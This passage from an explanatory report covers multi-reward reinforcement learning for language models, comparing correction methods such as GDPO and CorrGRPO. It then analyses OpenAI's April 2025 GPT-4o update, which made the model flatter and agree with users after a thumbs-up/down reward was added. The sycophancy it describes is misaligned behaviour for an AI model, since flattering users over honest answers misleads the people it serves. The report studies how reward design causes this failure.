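With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the correction makes the format weight negative when the correlation between the two scores is above 0.55. In one mathematics test the correlation was about 0.98, and the correction changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01. Training then penalized good formatting, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A negative weight was right for the branch manager's audit score, because the audit detected falsified records, but in this test the developer wanted good formatting.

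Olaleye and colleagues' full method also normalises each reward across a whole training batch, whereas GDPO normalises within each group of responses. In tests with three or four rewards where the model had to call software tools, the method's average training reward was nearly 4 per cent higher than GDPO's, but the researchers didn't test which of the two changes was responsible. Accuracy on new problems didn't improve, and it was slightly lower with four rewards. They add that no correction is needed if the weights are only meant to represent how much each raw reward is worth.

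A reward with a wide range can also dominate the standard deviation in the formula. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the variance. Its method adds the rewards up first but divides by a number based only on the correlations between them. This changes how strongly each group affects the model, but not which response in a group counts as best.

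They tested their method with seven coding rewards, including rewards for valid syntax, running without errors, passing every test and speed. With the largest model, 24.1 per cent of programs passed every test under their method, compared with 15.8 per cent under GRPO and 16.2 per cent under GDPO. But only 80.7 per cent ran without errors, compared with 85.5 per cent under GRPO and 84.2 per cent under GDPO. On average across four sets of coding problems, GDPO was clearly better than GRPO for only one of the four model sizes, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' tests may not carry over to every task.

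All these methods adjust the balance between qualities that the reward already measures. None of them would have made the medical answers shorter, because conciseness carried too little weight in the rubrics to begin with.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more likely to flatter and agree with users. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In May it published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

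According to this account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

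Adding a new signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the old signal is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 7. The honest answer wins by 5.6 to 5.4 if user ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 5.8 to 5.2 if they have 40 per cent. The user ratings might still be useful for other purposes. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

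Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The trial was a poor check for flattery, because people who enjoy it in ChatGPT will probably also enjoy it in a trial. The testers had a more independent view, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results.

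OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes from that of the new signal. The case is good evidence that an added measure can contribute to harm in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much of the harm the new signal caused.
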